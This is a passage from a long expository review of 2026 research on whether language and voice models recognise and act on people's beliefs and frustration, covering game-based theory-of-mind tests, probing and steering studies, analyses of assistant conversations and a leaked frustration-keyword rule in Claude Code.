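A model can also answer correctly about someone's mind and then fail to act on the answer. *Beyond Sally-Anne* (Rocca, Boukortt and colleagues, 2026) draws on a distinction from a 2024 paper by Matthew Riemer and colleagues, which argued that theory of mind tests for language models were broken. Literal theory of mind is the ability to track or predict what other people think and do, while functional theory of mind is the ability to use that knowledge to make sensible decisions. An assistant with only the literal kind could tell you that a user is lost and still send her the same instructions again.

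Slater, Mecattaf and colleagues (2026), in *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation*, tested six models on the same situations in two ways. In the usual test, the model reads about Sally and says where she thinks the marble is. In the action test, it has to make Sally believe that the marble is in the basket when it is in the box. The model can tell characters to enter or leave rooms, and can move or change objects. It could let Sally see the marble in the basket, send her out of the room and then move the marble to the box. Some harder tasks require the model to give one character a false belief about what another believes.

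Of the 600 tasks, 440 involved a false belief. Their published counts give these success rates for the four stronger models:

| Model | Answered all the questions correctly | Produced the required beliefs by acting |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 84% | 34% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 81% | 36% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 81% | 48% |
| GPT-5 | 77% | 80% |

Gemini was the best at answering questions and the worst of these four models at acting, while GPT-5 was the reverse. GPT-5 was the only model that did better than the 40 people who tried the action tasks, although its results varied more than theirs between settings such as a hospital and a wedding reception. On 74 tasks, it produced the right beliefs but got at least one question about the same situation wrong. It succeeded at 82 per cent of the tasks whose questions it had answered correctly and 73 per cent of the others, so its answers only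 weakly predicted its success at acting.

The low scores for acting do not prove that the other three models failed to understand beliefs. The models had to plan several steps and meet all the goals at once, and a model can fail at this even if it can infer what each character believes. The scene was also simpler than real life, because every character obeyed. Slater and colleagues point out that their test covers only beliefs, so it can't show whether a model that correctly identifies a frustrated person could work out how to help.

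### Choosing the same word

Rocca and colleagues designed a game in which a player succeeds only by considering what the other player knows. Two copies of a model receive different jobs, such as tailor and surgeon, and the same four words: bicycle, scalpel, fabric and stitches. They win if they choose the same word, but they can't communicate. The best choice depends on what each knows about the other:

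| Who knows what | Word both should choose | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Each knows the other's job | Stitches | Both jobs involve them |
| Only the tailor knows the other's job | Scalpel | The surgeon has only her own job to go on, and the tailor knows it |
| Neither knows the other's job | Bicycle | It favours neither job |

The instructions also tell each player what the other knows. Fourteen models each played 90 games. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro chose the expected word in nearly every game when at least one player knew the other's job. Most of the others did so in only 20 to 30 per cent of games in which one player knew more than the other. Two players choosing at random would both choose the expected word in about 6 per cent of games (one in 16), so these models did better than chance but still failed in most games. Usually, the player who knew both jobs chose as if the other player knew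 them too. An assistant makes a similar mistake if it knows that a service is down and treats a customer's repeated login attempts as carelessness.

When neither player knew the other's job, almost all the models failed unless the instructions told them to think about what the other player knew. Even Gemini 3.1 Pro struggled. However, some of these failures may be sensible choices. A tailor who sees "scalpel" on the list can guess that her partner is a surgeon or a nurse, and "stitches" then looks like a good choice for both of them, although Rocca and colleagues expected "bicycle".

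Gemini 3.1 Pro also wrote the scenarios and judged the models' written reasoning, which may have helped it. The game had only ten scenarios, and each model played with a copy of itself, so two players with the same habits could match without thinking about each other. People haven't been tested on the game yet, so we don't know how many would choose the bicycle.

The models' reasoning adds some evidence for Riemer's distinction. Many games failed because the models were wrong about what their partner knew, but in many other failed games they described both players' knowledge correctly and still chose different words. In the latter games, at least, better answers to questions about beliefs would not have helped.

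### Playing against an opponent who adapts

In a repeated game, a player can learn about an opponent from the opponent's choices, as people do in life. *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models* (Sohail, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) used two such games. In the first, the player is an employee who works or shirks while an employer decides whether to inspect. The employee does well by working only when an inspection is coming. The employer was a program that adapted to the player's choices, and each game lasted 150 rounds.

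With ordinary instructions, GPT-4.1 worked in 5 per cent of rounds and a DeepSeek model in 1 per cent, and the employer caught on to their shirking. The researchers then asked the models to predict the employer's choice before making their own, and used that prediction to select the best reply. GPT-4.1's average payoff rose from 18.5 to 27.8, about the same as the average for the 67 people who played. GPT-5 scored 26.6 without this help, also close to the human average.

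Sohail and colleagues conclude that the new instructions helped by improving the models' reasoning about the employer. GPT-4.1's results fit this explanation, since its predictions of the employer's choices were better than chance. But Gemini 2.0 Flash's average payoff rose from 14.2 to 22.4 even though its predictions were worse than chance. DeepSeek also improved, with predictions no better than chance. Making a prediction in each round probably led these two models to change their choices more often, which made them harder to exploit. A better result in a game is therefore weak evidence that a model understands its opponent better.

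The second game was rock-paper-scissors against three programs. The simplest did not reason about the player at all, and the most sophisticated tried to anticipate a player who was anticipating it. GPT-5 beat all three by more than people did. It did best against the most sophisticated program, while people did worse as the programs became more sophisticated. But people had only three seconds to choose, and GPT-5 had no such limit. Sohail and colleagues also used each person's choices to estimate how well that person had recognised the opponent's level. People who seemed better at this did not reliably score higher.

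Inferring what an opponent believes and using that belief are separate skills, and *Beyond Successful Play* (Xie, Zhao and Wilson, 2026) tests them separately with a game of hide-and-seek. There are two hiding places. The seeker wins by choosing the same place as the opponent, and the hider wins by choosing the other one. Because the opponent is a program, the researchers know exactly what it expects the player to do.

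GPT-5.4 chose the best next move in 67 per cent of 54 decisions when it was given the record of earlier rounds, and in 96 per cent when it was also told what the opponent believed. In a larger set of 24 matches, GPT-5.4 had to infer the opponent's belief from the record and report it as a probability. Its reports were less accurate than making the same fixed guess every time. The mean squared error (the average squared difference between the reported and true probabilities) was 0.027 for GPT-5.4 and 0.013 for the fixed guess.

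The samples are small, and a program that updates probabilities is an unusual opponent, but the result makes good scores on stories less surprising. A story about David and the wine describes everything he saw, so working out his belief takes one or two steps. GPT-5.4 did badly at inferring a belief from a long list of moves, although it could use the belief once it had it.

### When nobody states the goal

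The chess player who closed her app would be an easy case for the test with Amy. A model would read that she wanted to win, thought the result was up to her, and lost. It would only have to choose whether she felt joyful, grateful, frustrated or disappointed. Someone watching the real player would first have to work out that she wanted to win.

Even in the questions about Amy's goal, much of the inference depends on the list having only two colleges. Suppose an observer knows only that the state college rejected her, the private one accepted her, and she looks disappointed. Before the news, each college was equally likely to be her choice. Suppose also, using invented numbers, that the probability of her looking disappointed is 80 per cent if she wanted the state college and 10 per cent if she wanted the private one. Multiplying each by 0.5 gives 0.40 and 0.05, so the probability that she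 wanted the state college is 0.40 / (0.40 + 0.05), or about 89 per cent.

Now suppose that she could have wanted it for any of four equally likely reasons:

- Her family can't afford the private college.
- Her closest friend is going to the state college.
- She looks after her grandmother and wants to live at home.
- Only the state college teaches marine biology.

The probability of each reason rises from 12.5 to 22 per cent. The observer can still be 89 per cent sure which college she wanted, but can't tell why the rejection upset her. A grant would solve the first problem but not the second. The test marks "she wanted the state college" as correct in all four cases because its template doesn't include the reason.

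A story also omits most of what else happened that day, and every sentence about Amy bears on one of the questions. A real Amy might also have slept badly, argued with her parents about money and missed a bus, and an observer would have to decide which of these mattered. Long records of real events contain many facts that could support a wrong explanation, and a wrong explanation can easily mislead a model. Chung and colleagues took 249 questions that Jev had answered correctly and attached a reason to each of two answers, one right and one wrong. Jev chose correctly 99 per cent of the time when each answer had its own reason, but only 25 per cent of the time when the researchers swapped the reasons.

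Gandhi's template does include one event that affects people differently. The same two letters please Amy if she wanted the private college and upset her if she didn't, but the story states whether she wanted it. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cognition-Oriented Emotion Tracing from Causes to Consequences in Real-World Social Scenes*, ask the model to infer this kind of difference. They describe two students with the same poor exam result. One sees it as proof that she is a failure and feels sad, and the other sees it as a chance to improve and feels determined. Explaining either feeling requires both the result and the student's interpretation of it.

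One test uses 646 video clips of social scenes and 3,746 questions. In one clip, a customer in a shoe shop tells an employee that he is going to take the shoes without paying, because the shop doesn't allow its staff to chase thieves. The employee stays polite and offers him a different size. A model has to work out what the employee feels, how he hides it, what caused the feeling and how his behaviour affects the customer. The cause includes both the customer's announcement and the employee's earlier belief that this was an ordinary sale. This is close to the definition of a source of frustration as a goal and what blocks it.

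Models did substantially worse than people in a direct comparison. They tended to take behaviour at face value, mistaking an employee's politeness for a sign of a pleasant conversation, much as observers mistook the frustrated students' smiles for delight. When the models had to reconstruct a whole episode, they also invented plausible events that were not in the video and drew further conclusions from them, so a model's explanation of why a customer was upset could be convincing but false.

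Li and colleagues tried to prevent this with a method called TRACER. The model first lists what happens in the clip, then considers what those events mean to each person, including whether they matter to him and whether he can cope with them. Every later conclusion has to cite the facts or earlier conclusions that support it. TRACER did better than all the other models they tested on each of the five kinds of question, and it invented fewer events. A reader can follow the citations back to the clip and find the step where an explanation went wrong. However, the correct answers still come from the researchers' annotations, which may not match what the employee felt. For example, he may have minded having to be polite about the theft more than the theft itself.

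## What voice models register about a frustrated speaker and what they report

People show frustration in how they speak as well as in what they say. Many voice assistants lose information about how a person spoke because they pass only a transcript to a language model. Newer models process the audio directly, so they could detect irritation in a voice. Luo, Lu and Salam (2026), in *Voice-Native LLMs Hear Frustration but Do Not Listen to It*, tested whether eight of these newer models do. They also compared the internal activity of two of the models with what the models reported.

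### One question, four recordings

Luo and colleagues took 353 questions from four existing tests of general knowledge, graduate-level science, mathematics and instruction following. A language model rewrote each question to sound impatient without changing the task. One rewritten arithmetic problem began, "Seriously, can you just actually read this carefully and handle it properly this time?" A speech synthesiser then read both versions twice in the same voice, once calmly and once with the instruction to sound frustrated. This produced 1,412 recordings in 55 synthetic voices, with words and tone varied separately.

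The voices in these recordings are synthetic, so the labels "frustrated" and "calm" record how the synthesiser was told to sound, not what a speaker felt. To test whether people could hear the difference, ten listeners heard 15-second excerpts with neutral wording. They called 56 per cent of the frustrated voices frustrated, and 25 per cent of the calm ones. They were right 65.3 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing, so the frustration was audible but faint.

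Six of the models were commercial: two of Google's Gemini models, two of Xiaomi's MiMo models, ByteDance's Doubao and Meta's Muse Spark. The other two, Qwen2.5-Omni and MiMo-Audio, have open weights. Each model answered the questions. In a separate test, it labelled each voice as neutral or frustrated, with instructions to ignore the words:

| Wording | Voice | Share labelled frustrated, from the lowest model to the highest |
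|---|---|---|
| Neutral | Calm | 0 to 2.5% |
| Neutral | Frustrated | 0 to 3.1% |
| Frustrated | Calm | 40 to 75% |
| Frustrated | Frustrated | 41 to 77% |

The models judged the tone almost entirely by the words they were supposed to ignore. On the excerpts, frustrated wording raised the share of "frustrated" labels by 42 to 60 percentage points for the models, compared with 13 points for human listeners.

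Luo and colleagues conclude that the voice matters when the words agree with it. But the effect is small. When the wording was already frustrated, a frustrated voice added at most 5.9 points, for MiMo-V2.6-Pro. For three models, the effect clearly grew as the two voices differed more.

The models can respond to emotion in a voice when it is strong enough. When actors spoke neutral sentences very angrily, seven of the eight models labelled between 73 and 100 per cent of the recordings as frustrated, and none of them labelled a calm recording that way. The eighth, Muse Spark, labelled 21 per cent of the angry recordings as frustrated.

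A frustrated voice made no detectable difference to the accuracy of seven of the models' answers. Luo and colleagues point out that this is not evidence of robustness if a model doesn't register the frustration. MiMo-V2.6-Flash's accuracy was 7.7 points higher when the voice was frustrated, although it almost always labelled that voice neutral. The gain disappeared when the wording was frustrated too. It may have had little to do with emotion, since the frustrated recordings also differed in speed and pitch.

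Frustrated wording did not reliably change accuracy either, although here the models did register the frustration. They did not apologise or offer reassurance noticeably more often, but the instruction to "answer the audio task exactly" may have left them little room to do so.

### Patients who answer in one word

Synthetic voices reading exam questions in English are very different from real conversation. *Does the Voice Matter?* (Michael, Ellis and colleagues, 2026) used recordings of eye patients talking on the phone to an automated clinical agent. Most of the researchers work for Ufonia, a London company, and they can't share the recordings, so outsiders can't check the labels. They chose calls that were likely to contain frustration, such as those where the patient had given a low satisfaction rating.

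Patients said only one or two words in about 59 per cent of their turns, compared with 13 per cent in a widely used collection of acted speech. In one call, a patient answered "No" to a question about pain and said "No" again eighteen turns later, as the agent began to recite a summary. People who listened to the call judged only the second to sound frustrated, and a transcript can't show the difference.

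Three people labelled 150 turns, half of them frustrated, from six calls. All three agreed on 78.5 per cent of the turns, and on 75 per cent of the single-word turns. One of them then labelled another 564 turns from 24 more calls, 11.5 per cent of them as frustrated. These labels are observers' judgements, since nobody asked the patients how they felt.

Five models received each turn on its own, either as audio or as a transcript. The researchers first told the models to attend to the speaker's delivery in the audio or to the words in the transcript, then repeated the test with the same neutral instruction for both. The scores for the six calls are balanced accuracy, the average of the percentage of frustrated turns and the percentage of other turns that a model labelled correctly. Guessing would score 50.

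| Model | Sound, told to attend to delivery | Transcript, told to attend to words | Sound, neutral instruction | Transcript, neutral instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 71.3 | 66.7 | 66.0 | 67.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 67.3 | 64.0 | 67.3 | 66.7 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 64.0 | 68.7 | 66.7 | 67.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 52.7 | 65.3 | 56.7 | 68.7 |
| Voxtral Mini | 52.7 | 66.0 | 62.0 | 65.3 |

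Sound seemed to help only the two Gemini 2.5 models, and mainly when the researchers told them to listen for delivery. Their average advantage with audio was 4 points on the six calls and 3 points on all 30, but either difference could be due to chance. The other three models did better with the transcript.

Of the 39 frustrated one-word turns, each model found only three or four from the transcript. When told to listen, Gemini 2.5 Pro found 23 from the sound, 11 of them in a single call. But it also called 77 calm turns frustrated, so about three-quarters of the one-word turns it flagged were calm. With the neutral instruction, Gemini 2.5 Pro found only four. The newer Gemini 3.8 Flash found four even when told to listen, which fits the experiment by Luo and colleagues, where it almost never reported a frustrated voice.

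A clinic would care most about the frustrated patients that a system misses. Michael and colleagues counted the turns that both Gemini 2.5 models labelled not frustrated on every attempt. With transcripts, the models labelled 578 turns this way, of which 13.0 per cent were frustrated. With sound and the instruction to listen, they labelled 333 this way, of which 6.9 per cent were frustrated. Using sound therefore meant that the models missed fewer frustrated patients but left more turns for staff to check.

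The researchers also told three of the models what the agent had said just before the patient spoke, which could help because a curt "No." means more after the agent has asked the same question twice. Balanced accuracy changed by only −2.0 to +1.3 points in the transcript condition and −6.0 to +4.7 points in the sound condition, and all of these changes could be due to chance. With the added context, the models working from transcripts found three to five of the 21 frustrated one-word turns in the six calls, up from two.

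This result is weaker evidence against the value of context than it looks. The prompt told the models to use the agent's words only to understand what the patient was answering, not to judge the patient's mood, though a person would normally expect someone to be more irritated after a repeated question. The annotators could also listen to the surrounding turns, so they had more context than the models.

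Training a classifier on the calls themselves did not solve the problem. Michael and colleagues trained two classifiers on the output of WavLM, a speech-processing network, and tested them on patients whose calls they had left out of training. One classifier found 15 of the 21 frustrated one-word turns in the original six calls, but none of the 18 in the 24 added calls. The two sets of calls had different labellers and different rates of frustration, so the reason for the failure is unclear.

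As with the pupils, the label "frustrated" doesn't show what caused the frustration. A patient who snaps "No." may be tired of repeating himself, in pain, or unwilling to talk to a machine.

### Reading a signal that the model does not report

The models' answers can't show whether the frustrated voice left any trace inside them. To find out, Luo and colleagues used probes on the two open-weight models. A neural network converts a recording into long lists of numbers, one list after another, as the recording passes through its layers. A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on one of these lists to test whether it carries some piece of information. This one calculated a weighted sum and turned it into a probability:

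P(frustrated voice) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(*b* + *w*₁*h*₁ + *w*₂*h*₂ + …)))

The *h*'s are the network's internal numbers, and the probe learns the weights *w* and the constant *b* from labelled examples. Suppose there are only two numbers, with weights of 2 and −1, and *b* is zero. If a calm recording produces 0.2 and 0.5, the sum is −0.1 and the probability is 48 per cent. If the frustrated recording of the same question produces 0.6 and 0.3, the sum is 0.9 and the probability is 71 per cent.

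The researchers tested each probe on questions left out of its training and counted how often it scored the frustrated recording higher than the calm one. The frustrated recording was shorter in 234 of the 353 pairs, so a probe that detected only length could be right 66 per cent of the time. To correct for this, they calculated accuracy separately for pairs in which the frustrated recording was shorter and pairs in which it was longer, then averaged the two, so that a probe using only length would be right 50 per cent of the time.

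| Where the probe read the activity | Qwen2.5-Omni | MiMo-Audio |
|---|---|---|
| Middle of the part that processes sound | 67% | 69% |
| End of that part | 63% | 55% |
| Middle of the language model, during the recording | 60% | 54% |
| Last layer, at the point where the model answers | 61% | 54% |

The margin of error is about five points either way. In MiMo-Audio, the signal had faded to chance level by the time the model answered. Most of the drop came earlier, when the network compressed the sound into codes for the language model. A little information got through, since a probe in the middle of the language model reached 59 per cent after the researchers removed the effects of simple acoustic properties. In Qwen2.5-Omni, the decline from 67 to 61 per cent is small enough that it may not be real. The probe could still detect the frustrated voice when Qwen answered, yet Qwen labelled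 none of the 353 frustrated recordings as frustrated.

A successful probe shows that researchers can extract the information from the model, but not that the model uses it. The probe was trained on correct labels to find that information, and the model may never have been. Luo and colleagues also trained a classifier on 18 simple measurements of the recordings, such as pitch and loudness, and it reached 67 per cent without any language model. A network that recognises words has to preserve much of the sound, so traces of tone may remain in it even if the network doesn't use them. A failed probe doesn't prove that the information is absent, because a probe like this one finds only information that a weighted sum can pick out.

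### Changing the activity instead of reading it

Steering is a stronger test. Researchers change the network's internal activity and watch what happens to its output:

new activity = old activity + α × direction

The direction is a list of numbers, such as the average difference between a model's activity for frustrated and calm voices, and α sets the size of the push. If pushing Qwen's activity in this direction made it answer "frustrated", that would show the direction can affect its report. If nothing happened, the probe would probably have found a trace that Qwen's answer doesn't depend on. Luo and colleagues did not try this, so the claim in their title that the models don't listen rests on the models' answers. One weakness of steering is that a large push can produce activity that never occurs in normal use.

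In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) combined probes with steering to study the company's model Claude Sonnet 4.5. For each of 171 emotions, the model wrote 1,200 short stories in which a character felt that emotion. The researchers averaged the model's activity over the stories for one emotion and subtracted the average over all the emotions, which gave them a direction in the model's activity for each emotion.

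These directions responded to the meaning of a message, even when it did not name an emotion. For example, a user's message about the death of a dog activated the "sad" direction. When a user reported taking a painkiller, the activity changed with the dose, although the rest of the sentence stayed the same.

To test whether the directions affect behaviour, the researchers asked the model to choose between pairs of 64 activities and used its choices to give each activity an Elo score, a rating used in chess. The more an activity activated "blissful", the higher its score tended to be (a correlation of 0.71). This is correlational evidence, like a probe's. The researchers then added the "blissful" direction while the model read some of the activities, and the scores of those activities rose by 212 points on average. On the usual chess scale, that turns an even match into a 77 per cent chance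 of winning. Adding "hostile" lowered the scores by 303 points. Across 35 emotions, the effect of adding a direction closely followed its original correlation with the scores, which is good evidence that these directions influence the model's choices. Sofroniew and colleagues stress that this does not imply that the model feels anything.

### Whose feeling, and whose belief

To understand its user, a machine has to distinguish the user's feelings from everyone else's. According to Sofroniew and colleagues, the emotion directions track whichever emotion is relevant at that point in the text rather than persistently following one person or character, so they do not make this distinction by themselves. The model may still be able to keep track of each person by using earlier parts of the conversation.

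In Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), researchers measured the model's activity just before the assistant's reply, where both the user's feelings and the tone of the coming reply matter. All twelve test messages increased activity linked to "loving", including one about a break-in and one from a user whose colleague had stolen the credit for his work. The researchers link this to the assistant's tendency to reply with empathy. The assistant can also appear frustrated itself when it struggles with a task. If a program fails for the fifth time and activity linked to anger rises, an observer would need more evidence to know whether it concerns the user or the assistant.

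Language models can mix up people's beliefs too. In *Developmental Trajectories of Situation Modeling and Mentalizing in Transformer Language Models*, Rivière, Jones and Trott (2026) returned to the stories in which Marta moves David's wine from the garage to the fridge, but this time they asked about Marta. She always knows where the wine is because she moved it, yet the answers of the largest OLMo 2 model they tested also depended on whether David had seen her move it.

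Tests of earlier versions of the model, saved during training, showed that it learned to report simple facts about a scene before it could handle false beliefs. Late in the first stage of training, it improved on some stories in which David had missed the move, but suddenly got worse on some in which he had watched it and the last sentence said what he "thinks", so it may have relied partly on the wording. These results come from the model's answers and do not show how it represents beliefs internally. A probe for beliefs would have to distinguish David's belief from Marta's, and from the model's own information about where the wine is.

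### What a model can put into words

A network may be able to report only some of its activity. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew, Lindsey et al., 2026) compares language models with the human brain, where a small part of the activity is open to conscious thought and the rest runs automatically. People can describe the accessible part, control it and reason with it (Anthropic, *A global workspace in language models*, 2026). The neuroscientists Dehaene and Naccache write in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026) that the study located the reportable part of the model's activity in a band of intermediate layers.

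The researchers found it with a tool called the Jacobian lens. A Jacobian is a table that shows how much each output changes when each input changes slightly. MindBlog's *Do Language Models Have a Global Workspace?* (2026) describes how the lens measures the average effect of internal activity on what the model later writes, across many contexts. If a pattern of activity generally makes the word "frustrated" more likely later on, the model is close to producing that word. A probe can find information that has no such effect. The trace of a frustrated voice in Qwen2.5-Omni may be information of this kind, and the lens would be one way to check.

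The reasons a model gives for its judgements can be wrong. Michael and colleagues asked their models to explain each label. Gemini 2.5 Flash labelled one frustrated patient calm, citing the neutral, slightly agreeable tone in which he said "Yeah", when he had actually said "No". The explanation doesn't reveal how the model processed the sound. People often can't explain their own judgements of others either.

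Stanford University's Luo Lab (a different Luo from the voice study) says that researchers can inspect every component of a language model, but the principles by which the components work together remain unclear.

### A model with named variables

In a Bayesian model, the designer names each variable. Suppose that a program uses the ten listeners' results as its assumptions about voices, so a frustrated speaker sounds frustrated 56 per cent of the time and a calm one 25 per cent. Suppose also that 10 per cent of patients are frustrated when they answer a question for the first time, and 40 per cent when they answer it for the third time (both invented figures). A patient now says "No." and sounds frustrated. Bayes' rule gives these probabilities that he is:

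- First time: (0.10 × 0.56) / (0.10 × 0.56 + 0.90 × 0.25) = 20 per cent
- Third time: (0.40 × 0.56) / (0.40 × 0.56 + 0.60 × 0.25) = 60 per cent

If this program ignored the voice, the figures of 56 and 25 per cent would be equal, and a reader would notice at once. Testing whether Qwen ignores the voice took 706 recordings and a set of probes, and the answer is still incomplete without steering.

However, the program needs a way to detect that a half-second "No." sounds frustrated. In practice this would probably be another neural network, such as the one that found 15 of the 21 frustrated one-word answers in six calls and none of the 18 in the others. The most important input to the Bayesian calculation would then be hard to inspect, even though the calculation itself would be easy to follow.

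## Finding the source of frustration in written chats with AI assistants

A written chat has no tone of voice, but it records everything the user asked for and every answer the assistant gave, so a reader can often find which request the assistant misunderstood and how. Researchers can look for frustration by having a language model read whole conversations and describe what went wrong, by counting swear words with a simple program, or by asking users which answers let them down.

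### A quarter of a million conversations

*Human–AI Collaboration at Scale* (Shao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) analysed 249,834 conversations with Claude on Anthropic's consumer website from April and May 2026. The researchers wrote questions about the conversations, and Anthropic ran the questions through Clio, its tool for analysing chats in bulk. To protect users' privacy, the researchers received only statistics and summaries of groups of similar conversations, not the conversations themselves.

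They were interested in friction, which they define as anything in a conversation that slows a user's progress towards a goal. The analysis has five steps:

1. A language model decides whether the conversation contains any friction. Misunderstandings, wrong answers, unmet expectations and repeated clarifications all count.
2. If it does, the model describes what went wrong.
3. The model names the main source and assigns it to the user, the AI or both.
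4. It describes what the user did next.
5. It labels the friction productive, unproductive or mixed, depending on whether the difficulty led to progress.

The model flagged 49.7 per cent of the conversations. It assigned the sources like this:

| Source of the friction | Share of flagged conversations | Share of all conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Both sides, typically a vague request that the AI then misread | 42.0% | 20.9% |
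| The AI, mostly because it lacked an ability (28.5%) or made something up (8.3%) | 38.6% | 19.2% |
| The user, nearly always because the request was too vague | 19.4% | 9.6% |

One awkward moment is enough to flag a conversation, so half of all conversations can be flagged even if most turns go well. If each turn independently had a 10 per cent chance of going wrong, a conversation of seven turns would have a 52 per cent chance of containing at least one such moment, and one of twelve turns would have a 72 per cent chance. Conversations about trivial tasks averaged 6.5 turns and those with the highest stakes averaged 12.4, so high-stakes conversations would be flagged more often even if Claude handled every turn equally well.

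Users tried to solve the problem in 78.7 per cent of the flagged conversations. In about half, they repaired it directly, for instance by correcting Claude or pasting in text it couldn't open. In another 22.3 per cent, they repeated or reworded the request. Rewording worked less well than most other responses. When users challenged Claude's reasoning, the friction was productive in 81.5 per cent of conversations.

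### Whose opinion the source is

All these figures are based on a language model's judgments, and the researchers had little to check them against. For each question, they hand-labelled ten conversations from WildChat, a public collection of chats with ChatGPT. The answers from Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, at first matched only 56 per cent of their labels. They rewrote the questions until its answers matched all ten labels for each one.

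This final score is very weak evidence of accuracy on new conversations, because the researchers adjusted the questions to fit those ten. Even on ten new conversations, a model that is right only 75 per cent of the time would get a perfect score about 6 per cent of the time. Shao and colleagues acknowledge that they couldn't check the labels on the Claude conversations directly, and they expect some to be wrong.

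The question about the source of friction also limits the answers to the user's side, the AI's side or both, with no option for a cause outside the conversation or for "impossible to tell". A model may answer "both" when the source is unclear, which could account for some of the 42 per cent.

One of the WildChat conversations that the researchers reproduce shows how easily a reader can misidentify the source of a user's frustration. A user is trying to build a Firefox extension and keeps getting an error. The assistant says the quotation marks are the problem, and the user replies, "it's not the quotes we've done this before". Later, the assistant supplies an example file and the user asks whether it needs a name field. The assistant apologises for leaving the field out and sends a new version, although the first one already had it. A classifier that relied on the apology would wrongly record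 an omission by the assistant.

The larger problem is that friction and frustration are different things. In another WildChat example, a user asks which synthesiser was used on a song by Roy Ayers. The assistant suggests an ARP Odyssey, the user thinks it sounded more like a Minimoog, and the assistant agrees that this is possible. Shao and colleagues label the friction unproductive because the assistant gave way without settling the question, but the user may have been happy to hear that he might be right.

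The same analysis rated only 0.9 per cent of conversations as rude. Even if all of these contained friction, they would make up less than 2 per cent of the flagged conversations. Some users were surely frustrated without being rude, but these figures don't show how many. Bluntness is not a useful sign of frustration either, because the model rated 81.5 per cent of all conversations as blunt, meaning that users gave short commands without pleasantries.

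### Counting swear words

Anthropic's programming assistant, Claude Code, contained a much simpler method, a rule that compares each message with a fixed list of words and phrases. The rule became public when Anthropic accidentally published about 512,000 lines of the assistant's source code on 31 March 2026, which a company spokesperson blamed on a packaging error, according to *Inside Claude Code*. Scientific American's *WTF, Anthropic’s Claude Code keeps track of every time you swear* reports that the rule uses ordinary pattern matching, a decades-old technique, and no AI.

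The list includes "wtf", "horrible", "awful", "this sucks", "so frustrating", "damn it" and many stronger expressions. An outside developer copied it into a software package, docs.rs' *ai-agent 0.88.0*, and a reader posted the same list in the comments on Slashdot's *Claude Code Leak Reveals a 'Stealth' Mode for GenAI Code Contributions* (2026). If these copies are accurate, the rule would treat some invented messages as follows:

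| Message | Does the rule flag it? | Is the user frustrated? |
|---|---|---|
| "This is so frustrating" | Yes | Yes |
| "wtf, it works!" | Yes | Probably not |
| "Write a review of a horrible hotel" | Yes | Nothing suggests it |
| "I'm so frustrated" | No | Yes |
| "This is useless" | No | Probably |
| "You've deleted the same file three times" | No | Probably |

The rule counts "useless" only when it follows a particular swear word. The list is entirely in English, so the rule would miss nearly all frustration expressed in other languages.

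Alex Kim, a developer who analysed the code in *The Claude Code Source Leak* (2026), told Scientific American that a match doesn't change how Claude responds. Another developer, quoted in Futurism's *Rage Counter*, also concluded that the program only records the match as a statistic. Kim thinks Anthropic uses the matches to see whether users become more or less frustrated from one release to the next, which is plausible but unconfirmed. PC World, quoted by Slashdot, found nothing in the code that explains the rule's purpose, and Anthropic did not answer Scientific American's request for comment.

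A rule that misses most frustration can still help detect an increase in it. Suppose the rule catches 10 per cent of frustrated messages and wrongly flags 0.2 per cent of the others. If 500 of 10,000 messages are frustrated, it flags 69 messages, of which 50 are frustrated and 19 are not. If a faulty update doubles the number of frustrated messages to 1,000, it flags 118. Anthropic would notice the increase, even though the rule missed 900 frustrated messages. The count could also rise for other reasons, for example if more users who swear a lot joined.

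The rule can't identify what frustrated a user. "This sucks" may refer to the assistant's answer, the user's own code or a colleague's. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology told Scientific American that she was more concerned about what companies do with such information once they have it. A company that collects a count to compare software releases might later let it influence how individual users are treated, though they never agreed to that use.

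Agnost AI's *We Dug Into Claude Code's Source Code* claims that the program also surveys users in 0.5 per cent of sessions and has a command that uses a language model to rate the user's satisfaction and choose a type of friction, such as "wrong approach" or "excessive changes". These categories would be more useful than a count of swear words. But Agnost sells software for detecting frustration, and its list of words differs from the copies others published. It also claims, without data, that its customers catch problems two to three weeks before users start leaving. Surveys about swearing at chatbots deserve similar caution when a company that sells such software runs them, because it benefits from high numbers.

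### Asking users which answers disappointed them

A better test compares a detector's output with users' own reports. *Beyond Fluent Responses* (Saito, Numaya and colleagues, 2026) used ChatGPT conversations in which users had marked the answers that dissatisfied them. The English part contains 824 user messages from 107 conversations. Messages that directly follow a marked answer count as dissatisfied, and these make up 17.8 per cent of the total. The task was to identify them from the text.

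A detector gives each message a score and raises an alarm if the score is above a chosen threshold. A lower threshold catches more messages that express dissatisfaction but causes more false alarms. Saito and colleagues therefore used a measure that averages the share of correct alarms over all possible thresholds. Random guessing would get 17.8 per cent on this measure, the same as the share of messages that express dissatisfaction.

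The best detectors scored about 33 per cent. One of them, a small language model trained on labelled examples, scored 33.1 per cent when it read only the user's message and 32.0 per cent when it read only the assistant's preceding answer. The user's reaction therefore added little or nothing to what the model could guess from the answer alone. OpenAI's much larger GPT-5.1, which had no such training, scored 25.9 per cent from the user's message, but it could only answer yes or no, which probably put it at a disadvantage on a measure that rewards finer-grained scores.

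The researchers also tried anomaly detection, which looks for messages that are unlike the others. They converted each message into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and then measured how far it lay from its nearest neighbours. They tested this method in four languages, with and without the message that the same user had sent before:

| Language | Dissatisfied messages | Guessing | User's message alone | With the user's previous message | With the assistant's answer |
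|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 147 of 824 | 17.8% | 20.0% | 32.8% | 27.5% |
| Polish | 20 of 152 | 13.2% | 15.9% | 16.7% | 37.5% |
| Spanish | 6 of 29 | 20.7% | 25.6% | 30.6% | 41.0% |
| Japanese | 50 of 192 | 26.1% | 31.7% | 30.7% | 35.4% |

Including the previous message greatly improved detection in English. In one conversation, a user asked for an Instagram profile text for a shop that sells Apple Watches, and then wrote only "SHORTER". A detector can infer little from that word alone, but the change from a full request to a single word is a clue. The messages that became easier to detect with this context averaged 10 words, compared with 28 for those the method could already detect.

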